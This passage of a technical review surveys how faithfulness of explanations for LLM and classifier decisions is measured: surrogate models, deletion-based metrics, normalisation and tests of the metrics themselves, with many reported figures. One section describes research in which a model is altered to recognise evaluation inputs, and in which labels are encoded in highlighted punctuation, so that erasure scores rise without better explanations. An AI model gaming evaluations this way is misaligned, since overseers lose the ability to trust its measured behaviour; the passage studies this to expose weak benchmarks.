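The surrogate still ranks the sentences in exactly the right order. Deleting the sentence about the collector reduces the LLM's log-odds to −0.4 and changes its label. Ranking the sentences by how much deleting each one alone changes the LLM's confidence gives the same order as the surrogate's scores, so the deletion rank correlation is 1. But if 30 of 100 letters have a total between 1 and 3, the surrogate mislabels all 30 and label agreement is 70%. These errors don't affect the erasure metrics, which use the surrogate's ranking but not its label.

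This error is much easier to fix than reliance on the wrong feature. Comparing the two sets of labels on a modest sample of letters would show that the surrogate assigns the label "other" too often, and changing one number would correct it. The surrogate that relies on threats would need to learn a different feature.

### What each combination of scores supports

Each test can miss an error that the other detects, so a tester needs both. A high score in the table means one well above what an uninformative explainer would get.

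| | High erasure scores | Low erasure scores |
|---|---|---|
| High label agreement | On similar texts, the surrogate predicts the LLM's label and finds text that affected it. | The surrogate can predict the LLM's labels on similar texts, but its top sentences are not evidence of the LLM's reasons. |
| Low label agreement | The ranking shows which sentences affected a label the LLM has already given, but the surrogate can't predict new labels. | The scores support neither use. |

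High scores on both tests don't establish how the LLM combines the evidence. For example, the word-counting program and the lookup table described earlier would each pass both tests as an explanation of the other.

A surrogate can have high label agreement but a low erasure score, as ProtoSurE did for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, measured by deletion rank correlation. A low score doesn't always mean that the surrogate relies on the wrong text, because repeated evidence and the unnatural texts that deletion creates can also lower it.

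A surrogate can also score well on both label agreement and reasoning fidelity without always getting both right on the same text. If it matches the LLM's label on 90% of letters and finds the decisive sentence on 80%, it does both on between 70% and 80% of letters. Someone who wants the reason for one decision needs both to be right for that letter, so testers should report the share of letters where both are right.

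### Do models with the same labels usually share reasons?

These examples show that this can happen, but not how often. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, most of them tables of numbers and categories. All five models gave the same label on about 68% of the test cases. For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana B correlated the models' rankings of the features by SHAP score.

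In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. On census records, for example, marital status, family relationship and occupation contributed most to a tree-based model's prediction of someone's income, while education, sex and age contributed most to the linear model's.

A surrogate is usually a simpler kind of model than its target, so the lower figure may be more relevant. However, these models were trained on the correct labels rather than on each other's outputs. SHAP scores were also exact for the trees but estimated from samples for the linear model, which could account for part of the difference.

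### Eleven LLMs as surrogates for one another

Chlenski and colleagues compared the log-odds of eleven LLMs, and also which parts of the prompt influenced each model's answers. They wanted to know whether researchers can study an open model, whose internals they can inspect, and apply what they learn to a closed one. They used four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all released in 2024 or 2025. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models don't return token probabilities.

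Unlike in the earlier settings, these surrogates were not trained to imitate their targets, and agreement was measured as the squared correlation (r²) between log-odds rather than the share of matching labels.

The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. With log-odds that compare "true" with "false", for each question x,

effect of sentence i = log-odds(x) − log-odds(x without sentence i)

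Chlenski and colleagues measured prediction fidelity, the r² between two models' log-odds over all the questions, and attribution fidelity, the r² between the two models' sentence effects. The 27,516 sentences included the instruction and the question as well as the passage.

Attribution fidelity resembles deletion rank correlation. The tester uses the surrogate's sentence effects as importance scores and compares them with the target's effects. Both measures have the same weakness when a text repeats evidence.

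The table gives the median over all 55 pairs of models. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two options fills a blank. In ANLI, it decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In RACE, it answers reading questions with four options. ANLI and RACE have more than two labels, so for those two Chlenski and colleagues used the RV coefficient, a related measure whose values are not comparable with r².

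| Test | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on the effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Agreement on log-odds was higher in 360 of the 385 comparisons (55 pairs on each of the seven tests). On BoolQ with sentences deleted, it was higher for every pair. But the pairs varied widely. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters reached 0.826 on sentence effects, while the lowest pair reached 0.031.

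Deleting single words reduced agreement on effects from 0.451 to 0.168. The drop was just as large among the open models, which gave identical results every time, so random variation in the closed models' output didn't cause it. An open model may therefore be a poor guide to which words matter to a closed model, even if it is a reasonable guide to which sentences matter.

### How much of the agreement is only about the answer?

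The gap between LLMs' agreement on answers (0.718) and on reasons (0.451) nearly disappears when the comparison covers only questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models also answer correctly. The overall scores may therefore overstate how much more LLMs agree on answers than on reasons.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on sentence effects | Pairs with higher agreement on log-odds |
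|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Much of the agreement on log-odds comes from the separation between true and false statements. Suppose half the statements are true, and two models each have average log-odds of +5 on true statements and −5 on false ones. Within each group, the two models' log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, so one model's confidence doesn't predict the other's and r² is 0. But over all the statements, the variance is 25 between the groups and 4 within them, so the correlation is 25/29 = 0.86 and r² is 0.74.

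Sentence effects don't get the same boost, because each effect is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, and an offset of +5 or −5 present in both cancels out. Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity are therefore not on a common scale, so the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 doesn't measure how much more the answers agree than the reasons do.

Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly restricts the log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The r² for the log-odds is only about 0.2 on these questions, although the models give the same label on all of them by definition. One model's sentence effects account for only 51% to 56% of the variation in the other's, so the reversal doesn't show that the models agree more on reasons than on labels.

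Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution fidelity, so pairs that agreed more on log-odds generally also agreed more on sentence effects.

### How much agreement could there have been?

Two models could agree to some extent without responding to what a sentence says, and random variation could keep them from agreeing perfectly. Chlenski and colleagues estimated these lower and upper limits on agreement for BoolQ.

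For the lower limit, they shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position, from questions with the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. This removed any link between those effects and the content of particular sentences, but r² was still 0.175 because deleting the question weakens both models' answers regardless of the passage. Among passage sentences alone, r² was only 0.017 after shuffling, compared with 0.404 for the real effects. This is the best evidence that the models share some of their reasons.

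To estimate the upper limit, they ran every model five more times. Random variation affected the pair GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the most, but even with that much variation, two models with identical underlying effects could have reached about 0.913. Correcting every pair for this variation raised the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from real differences between the models.

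*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* shows why the upper limit matters. In that study, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six LLMs answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the concepts that either model listed appeared in both lists. Much of this gap may come from variation in what a model happens to list rather than from differences between models, because when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, that model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

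Chlenski and colleagues left cases out of the BoolQ figures when an answer's probability was missing. This could happen when an answer was very unlikely, because the closed models and the larger Llama models returned probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, the exclusion typically left about 75% of the sentence deletions and removed those where GPT-4.1 was most confident.

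Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical output in all five repeat runs, but its sentence effects correlated at only 0.925 with those measured about two months earlier. An explanation tested against a closed model may need to be retested later.

### Similar attention, different effects

Similar attention weights may not show that two models work in the same way, though researchers sometimes take them as a sign of it. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention to each sentence agreed closely among the five open models whose internals they could read, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention barely predicted the effect of deleting a sentence from another model's prompt, with a median r² of 0.002.

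This is partly because attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can move the log-odds in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of the effect, r² rose to 0.20, or 0.14 for passage sentences alone. Attention therefore carries some information about how much a sentence matters, but very little about which answer it supports.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

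A user can't tell from an average over thousands of questions whether to trust the explanation of one answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for a way to identify the questions on which an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, is a good guide to GPT-4o.

They used *support*, their term for the most that any single passage sentence strengthens Qwen's own answer. Calculating it requires no access to GPT-4o. In the top third of questions by support, the most influential passage sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest.

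Choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's choice on 29% of the high-support questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched on 63%. Much of Qwen's success was therefore on sentences that are easy to find without a model. Results were similar for other closed or remotely hosted models, with matches on 76% to 86% of the high-support questions and 43% to 53% of the rest.

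Qwen's confidence was not a reliable sign of support. Across six target models, the median match was 57% on the one-third of questions where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the others. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for instance when several sentences support the same answer.

Support works mainly for answers of "true", which made up more than 80% of the high-support questions. When the answer is "true", the passage usually says so in one sentence, but an answer of "false" may depend on something the passage never mentions. Deleting sentences can't reveal that kind of reason, just as it can't explain why a letter with no collector's name was labeled "other".

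The surrogate also has to share the target's mistakes to explain them. When a target model answered a high-support question wrongly and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models' top sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly instead, they matched only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than on low-support questions. It is therefore worth checking that the two answers match before using Qwen's explanation, though a match doesn't guarantee that the reasons are the same.

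## When do text-deletion scores mislead?

An erasure score depends on how an LLM responds to altered texts, such as a review with its key sentences removed. The LLM's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the remaining text is strange. The score also depends on how much text the tester removes, how the LLM combines evidence, and how closely the explainer's calculation resembles the metric. Any of these can change the score without making the explanation more or less faithful.

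### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting one word from "The room was spotless" can leave "The room was". This is an *out-of-distribution* input, meaning that it is unlike the texts in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that when a single trained model does worse on such an input, the change of words caused the drop, because the tester changed nothing else. Hase, Xie and Bansal were therefore unconvinced, in this case, by the usual complaint that nobody could tell whether a model did worse because information was missing or because the text was unfamiliar.

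Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the model's random starting parameters. They give the example of BERT trained to label single words as positive or negative. If the tester replaces each word with a mask token (a placeholder symbol), every importance score is the model's confidence for the word minus its confidence for the placeholder. The sentiment training never included the placeholder, so the model's confidence for it is largely arbitrary.

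The score also depends on how the tester removes a word. Deleting it moves the following words up. Padding keeps them in place and fills the gap with a token that the attention mask hides from the model. A mask token leaves a visible placeholder, which BERT can interpret because it was originally trained largely to guess masked words. Most LLMs that generate text have no equivalent token.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, which fell least when they used mask tokens or switched off attention to the removed words. On film-review sentences, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than switching off attention did. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the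 gaps with likely words from a language model produced the most natural texts, but accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method. The new words may have added false evidence, so lower accuracy doesn't only measure how strange the altered text is.

Their remedy was to train the models on incomplete texts too, by pairing every training example with a copy that had the same label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

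The erasure scores changed too, mostly for the worse. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best of many random word selections fell from 55.8 points with ordinary training to 31.6 with the new training. Hase and colleagues think the higher figure was misleading, because it is easier to find a deletion that sends confidence to 0 or 1 when the model wasn't trained on text like what the deletion leaves.

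*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that masking is a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts. A company can meet this condition when it builds a classifier, but an outside auditor can't retrain a closed LLM, and retraining an open one would produce a different model from the one whose decisions needed explaining.

### Do LLMs cope better with fragments?

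LLMs are trained on far more varied text than a small classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews, so deletion may disturb them less. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. When ChatGPT classified 100 sentences from film reviews, deleting a single word usually had little effect on its confidence. But ChatGPT stated its confidence as a number, usually a round one such as 0.8 or 0.9, so rounding could have hidden many small effects. It also sometimes refused to classify incomplete sentences until the prompt asked for a best guess even if the sentence made no sense.

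Other evidence suggests that LLMs are less robust to altered text. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) concluded that the LLMs of the time were not. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) cites studies in which LLMs tolerated mild noise but not heavier corruption, and one in which changes in spacing changed accuracy by up to 76 points. In its own experiments, breaking words into fragments did more harm at moderate levels than at extreme ones. If deletion has a similar effect, a classifier's confidence could fall and then recover during an erasure test for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the deleted words.

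None of this work tests the removal of whole sentences, which leaves the remaining sentences intact. A review with four sentences instead of five is still an ordinary review, so an LLM seems much more likely to tolerate this kind of deletion. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder might make tolerance less likely. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that LLMs are poor at detecting omitted text and improve substantially when a placeholder marks the gap. An LLM is therefore more likely to treat a shortened review as complete if the tester deletes the sentence without marking the gap.

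Deletion scores can also mislead because an LLM can fill in what is missing. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect with every method, since a model can write plausible text from memory. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that an LLM may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed. They consider deletion tests unreliable for LLMs partly for this reason, but they also accept that such a result can count against the explanation. If the label stays the same without the words, the LLM didn't need them. Testing the LLM on an empty review can help interpret the result, because it shows which label the LLM falls back on.

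Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that removing a single comma can change an LLM's output, and they recommend measuring this sensitivity separately. A simple control is to delete other text of the same length. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.90 for the full review, 0.55 without the two top-ranked sentences, and 0.70 on average without two random ones. Deleting the top-ranked sentences rather than random ones then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.35 drop. The other 0.20 is the average effect of deleting that much text, whether by removing evidence, making the text unnatural, or both.

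### Removing words in part

A tester can weaken every word according to its score instead of deleting a few words. Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed this in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, partly to keep the input closer to the original and partly so that the metrics would use the size of the scores as well as their order.

A model represents each word or word piece as a list of numbers. If a word has a score of 0.7, the soft version of sufficiency keeps each of its numbers with probability 0.7 and sets the rest to zero. The soft version of comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 0.3. Let D₀ be the fall in confidence when every number is zero, D(keep) the fall in the first test and D(remove) the fall in the second, counting any rise as zero. The formulas for Soft-NS and Soft-NC, where N stands for "normalised", then simplify to

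Soft-NS = (D₀ − D(keep)) / D₀

Soft-NC = D(remove) / D₀

Suppose confidence is 0.90 for the original text, 0.50 with everything zeroed, 0.80 in the keeping test and 0.70 in the removal test. Soft-NS is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for ordinary sufficiency. Both metrics require access to the model's word vectors, so they can't be used on closed LLMs. Zhao and Aletras found that the soft metrics scored real explanations above random ones more often than the hard metrics did.

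In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that an explainer that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which makes the keeping test easier to pass. They used a version of the test for LLMs that keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector at random and measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while six established attribution methods kept 8 to 21. Random scores also had a higher Soft-NS (0.132) than all six methods (0.032 to 0.089).

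Their correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

Here m is the number of tokens. A power above 1 lowers the scores and a power below 1 raises them, but neither changes their order. Suppose two explainers score the three words of "Truly spotless room", and the tester wants to keep half the words on average.

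| | Explainer A, original | Explainer A, α = 1.47 | Explainer B, original | Explainer B, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Truly | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Room | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Expected words kept | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 1.50 |

Before the correction, A would keep about twice as many words as B. Afterwards, they keep the same number on average and differ only in how likely each word is to be kept. In the removal test, the same adjusted scores determine each word's chance of removal, so the expected number removed is also equal. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction is limited because a score of exactly 0 stays at 0 under any positive power. If an explainer scores 40% of the words at 0, the test can never keep more than 60% of them.

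The Grad-ELLM paper compared nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaging over three classification datasets and two generation datasets. Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the model, ReAGent replaces words using a second language model, and Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines attention and gradients.

| Method | Llama, Soft-NS | Mistral, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral, Soft-NC |
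|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
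| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

No method was consistently best on Soft-NS, and with Llama, none won outright on more than one of the five datasets. On Soft-NS, the correction moved random scores to last place, where they should be, but on Soft-NC they still beat three methods with Llama and two with Mistral.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Soft-NC is also fragile. With Llama, Grad-ELLM would drop to fourth without the BoolQ dataset, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. The BoolQ scores are also peculiar. Even random scores reached a Soft-NC of 1.89, and a value above 1 means that zeroing part of the prompt changed Llama's output more than zeroing all of it. Lost evidence can't easily explain that. Either the partly zeroed prompts were very unusual inputs for Llama, or a few texts with a tiny D₀ inflated the average.

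On film-review sentences, most explanation methods beat random scores on Soft-NS only when about half or more of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether Llama needed the context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that inputs with zeroed vectors may still be unlike natural text, and zero vectors were among the more disruptive removal methods Hase and colleagues tried on BERT. Huang and Chan's correction makes the comparison between explainers fairer but doesn't make the inputs more natural.

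### Scores on different scales

A perfect explanation can score differently on two models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up the weights of four features. One model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when all four features are present. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the same average as comprehensiveness, except that the paper leaves out the step with nothing removed.

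If the ranking is correct, the first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by an average of 0.90, only because more of it depends on one feature. The score also depends on how a model combines features. In their example, the best possible score is 0.60 when either feature of a pair is enough, as with the two sentences about a clean room in the earlier review, and 0.925 when the model needs both features of each pair.

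Real models vary at least as much. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on short Yelp reviews. The highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They rescale each score between the lowest and highest attainable for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

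The paper's displayed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm uses this version.

Dividing by the score of a random ranking is an alternative that takes less computation. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) does this, so any value above 1 is better than random. Applying both methods to the two toy models shows that the methods measure different things.

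| | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, correct ranking | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| AOPC, top two features swapped | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| AOPC, average of random rankings | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Correct ranking divided by random | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Correct ranking, normalised | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top two swapped, normalised | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Without rescaling, a flawed explanation of the second model (0.775) scores higher than a perfect explanation of the first (0.75). Normalising corrects this, but dividing by the random score doesn't, because a random ranking scores the same on both models. That ratio does show whether an explanation is better than guessing, but it becomes unstable when the random score is close to zero. For example, a comprehensiveness of 0.18 is 18 times a random score of 0.01 but only 9 times a random score of 0.02.

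Edin and colleagues found that normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of attribution methods on a single model. On news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Normalising is therefore necessary when comparing LLMs, but usually not when choosing an explainer for one LLM. Averages over several LLMs, like those for ProtoSurE, give more weight to the LLMs whose scores have a wider range.

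The number of classifier calls needed to find the limits depends on the number of units. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which builds a deletion order one unit at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² calls for N units. B = 5 was enough on most datasets, but the news articles needed B = 1,000. With B = 5, a review of 193 words and word pieces would need about 186,000 calls. Using sentences as units makes the exact calculation feasible. A ten-sentence review has 3,628,800 possible deletion orders but only 1,024 possible combinations of sentences, and one call per combination is enough to find both limits.

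Normalising the scores doesn't remove the problem of unnatural inputs. The highest attainable score may come from a deletion order that happens to create a text the model handles badly, which would make a faithful explanation look worse than it is.

### When the explainer and the metric do the same thing

Occlusion should, by definition, score perfectly on deletion rank correlation, but in practice it may not. In the ChatGPT experiment, its correlations were 0.00 and −0.02 because many words had tied scores and Huang and colleagues broke the ties at random.

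The overlap extends beyond occlusion. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion tests that measure changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing each token. They also chose how many of the LLM's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset by comparing its scores on their own soft metrics. This gave Grad-ELLM an advantage on those metrics, which could explain some of its small leads.

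If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one can search directly for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Its rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of the existing methods. A version that kept only one partial order at a time still beat LIME and took less than a tenth of the time.

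Such rankings may exploit quirks of the two metrics, so Zhou and Shah also checked metrics that the search had not optimised. Following the search's ranking, they had to remove 25.2% of the words to change the label, the smallest share for any method, compared with 28.1% for LIME. On deletion rank correlation, the search scored 0.438, below LIME's 0.527. When they shuffled the rankings slightly, the search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than the other methods' but stayed the highest. Direct optimisation therefore did little visible harm in this case, though most of these checks also rely on deletion and would share its faults. A high score on the metric that an explainer optimises is still no evidence that it found the model's reasons.

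### Raising the score without improving the explanation

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised erasure scores by changing the model instead of the explainer. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers trained a second model to distinguish ordinary texts, the words an explanation had selected, and texts with those words removed. The combined system returned the classifier's usual output for ordinary texts, full confidence in the label for the selected words alone, and zero confidence in it for texts without those words.

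The classifier's accuracy on ordinary film reviews didn't change, and neither did the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness scores did.

| Explanation | Original comprehensiveness | After the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After the manipulation, randomly chosen words scored higher than any of the real explanations had before it. The manipulation requires control of the model, so a company reporting on its own classifier could use it, but an explainer's designer couldn't use it on someone else's LLM. Even without dishonest intent, training a model on incomplete texts, as Hase and colleagues did, greatly changes erasure scores while barely affecting accuracy on complete texts. In both cases, the score depended largely on how the model behaved on texts that users never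 send.

One proposed defence is to test the selected words on a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues showed that this can fail too, because a model that has already predicted the label can encode it in its selection, for instance by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". They found encodings of this kind that achieved the best possible scores. They also object that a separate or retrained model is not the model being explained.

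Their manipulation works because texts with missing words are easy to recognise. It should be harder when whole sentences are deleted, since a shortened review can look like an ordinary one, but they didn't test this.

### Words or sentences?

Deleting words rather than sentences locates the evidence more precisely, but the effects are often too small to measure. Huang and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask how much one word in a long sentence affected the judgement of an LLM that reads in a fairly human way, since people couldn't say this about their own judgements either. Rankings of words are also harder to tell apart than rankings of sentences. In a text of 100 words, one word might determine the label, and removing it might cause the maximum fall in confidence. Ranking that word fifth instead of first would lower the average fall only from 1.00 to 0.96 of that maximum. With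 five sentences, ranking the decisive one second instead of first would lower it to 0.80.

Deletion scores can mislead in comparisons between models, because many tests delete tokens and models split words into tokens differently. "Spotless" may be one token for one model and two for another, so removing the top 20% of tokens removes different amounts of text. Zhao and Aletras suspect that this explains much of the difference they found between monolingual and multilingual models. In English, the comprehensiveness of explanations was 1.59 times the random score for RoBERTa and 1.21 times for its multilingual counterpart. With the soft metric, both ratios were about 1.20, so the apparent difference between the models depended on how the test removed text.

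Deleting whole sentences keeps the text grammatical and needs far fewer LLM calls, but a single sentence can contain evidence both for and against a label. Deleting "The room was spotless, but breakfast was cold" might leave the LLM's confidence unchanged even if both halves affected it strongly. A sentence's meaning can also depend on the one before it, as with "This one was the opposite" in the earlier hotel review.

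Sentence length can also distort deletion scores, because a long sentence usually contains more evidence than a short one. Deleting one sentence out of four might remove a tenth of the words or more than half. A tester can account for this by comparing each ranking's score with the scores from random deletions of about the same number of words.

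## How can the metrics themselves be tested?

Different erasure metrics can give conflicting rankings of the same explanations. Chan and colleagues give an example with the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", which a small network labelled positive. They explained the label with four methods and scored the explanations with two metrics. Occlusion ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but the two swapped places on the decision flip fraction.

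To test a metric, a tester needs two explanations and an independent reason to think one is more faithful. Relying on another metric for that reason would be circular, and agreement with human highlights measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers have instead made one explanation deliberately bad, edited the model's knowledge, or trained a model to depend on a clue they planted.

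### Real explanations against random ones

Chan and colleagues define a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

For v, they gave every word a random score, unrelated to the model. For u, they picked one of six methods at random: LIME, occlusion, two versions of plain gradients and two of Integrated Gradients. A real explanation may occasionally be worse than a random one, so they allowed for a probability ε that a pair is the wrong way round. They proved that such pairs change the measured diagnosticity by at most ε. If 5% of pairs are the wrong way round and the measured diagnosticity is 75%, the true value could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

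They tested six metrics on BERT and on a small convolutional network (CNN), using 8,000 pairs for each model on each of three datasets. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Insertion correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
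| Deletion correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top-word flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest diagnosticity and needed few model calls. However, their diagnosticity was only very slightly higher than that of insertion correlation, and they needed few calls because the paper used only five cut-offs.

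The top-word flip scores far below chance, partly because a tie counts as a failure. A tie occurs whenever both deletions change the label or neither does. The metric usually rates the two explanations equally rather than rating the wrong one higher.

Deletion correlation had an unfair advantage on the pairs that included occlusion, because it should rank occlusion above random scores almost every time. If those were a sixth of the pairs, its accuracy with BERT on the other pairs was only about 60%.

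The larger problem is that scoring real explanations above random ones is a weak test of a metric. People who use these metrics want to compare explainers such as SHAP and LIME, whose scores may differ much less. Suppose the difference between two explanations' scores on a single text is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.14. If real explanations score 0.10 higher than random ones on average, the real one will score higher 76% of the time. If the better of two real explainers scores only 0.02 higher on average, it will score higher 56% of the time. Averaging over a thousand texts would still reveal the smaller difference. But it wouldn't correct a metric that consistently gives the worse explainer a higher score, and a comparison with random explanations might never expose that bias.

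All of these figures come from models much older than today's LLMs. On an LLM, a metric can fail even the minimal test, as soft sufficiency did before Huang and Chan corrected it.

### Same answer, different reason

Chan and colleagues suggested using a model simple enough to interpret directly, such as a linear regression, so the faithful explanation would be known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) achieved something similar with an LLM in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, changes information stored in the LLM without changing its answer.

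A metric can be tested by editing a model so that its answer stays the same but the reason for it changes. For example, when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, the original model answers two, counting the grape and the kiwifruit. The model is then edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. It still answers two, but now counts the countertop and the kiwifruit. An explanation that cites the grape is therefore faithful to the original model but not to the edited one. A good metric should give a higher score to whichever explanation fits the model under test, and random guessing would pick the right one half the time.

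The four tasks are object counting, fact-checking, analogies and multi-hop questions. In fact-checking, the model judges a claim that has the same truth value after the edit, but for a different reason. In the analogy task, France is to Paris as Greece is to Athens because both cities are capitals. After an edit to the capitals, the analogy holds only because each city is in its country. The multi-hop task has 200 questions that each require several facts in sequence, one of which is edited.

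The metrics evaluate explanations written in words. Four alter the reasoning that an LLM writes before its answer and check whether the answer changes. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with meaningless symbols, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the explanation with those that influenced the answer. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the answer, and Counterfactual Edits checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer.

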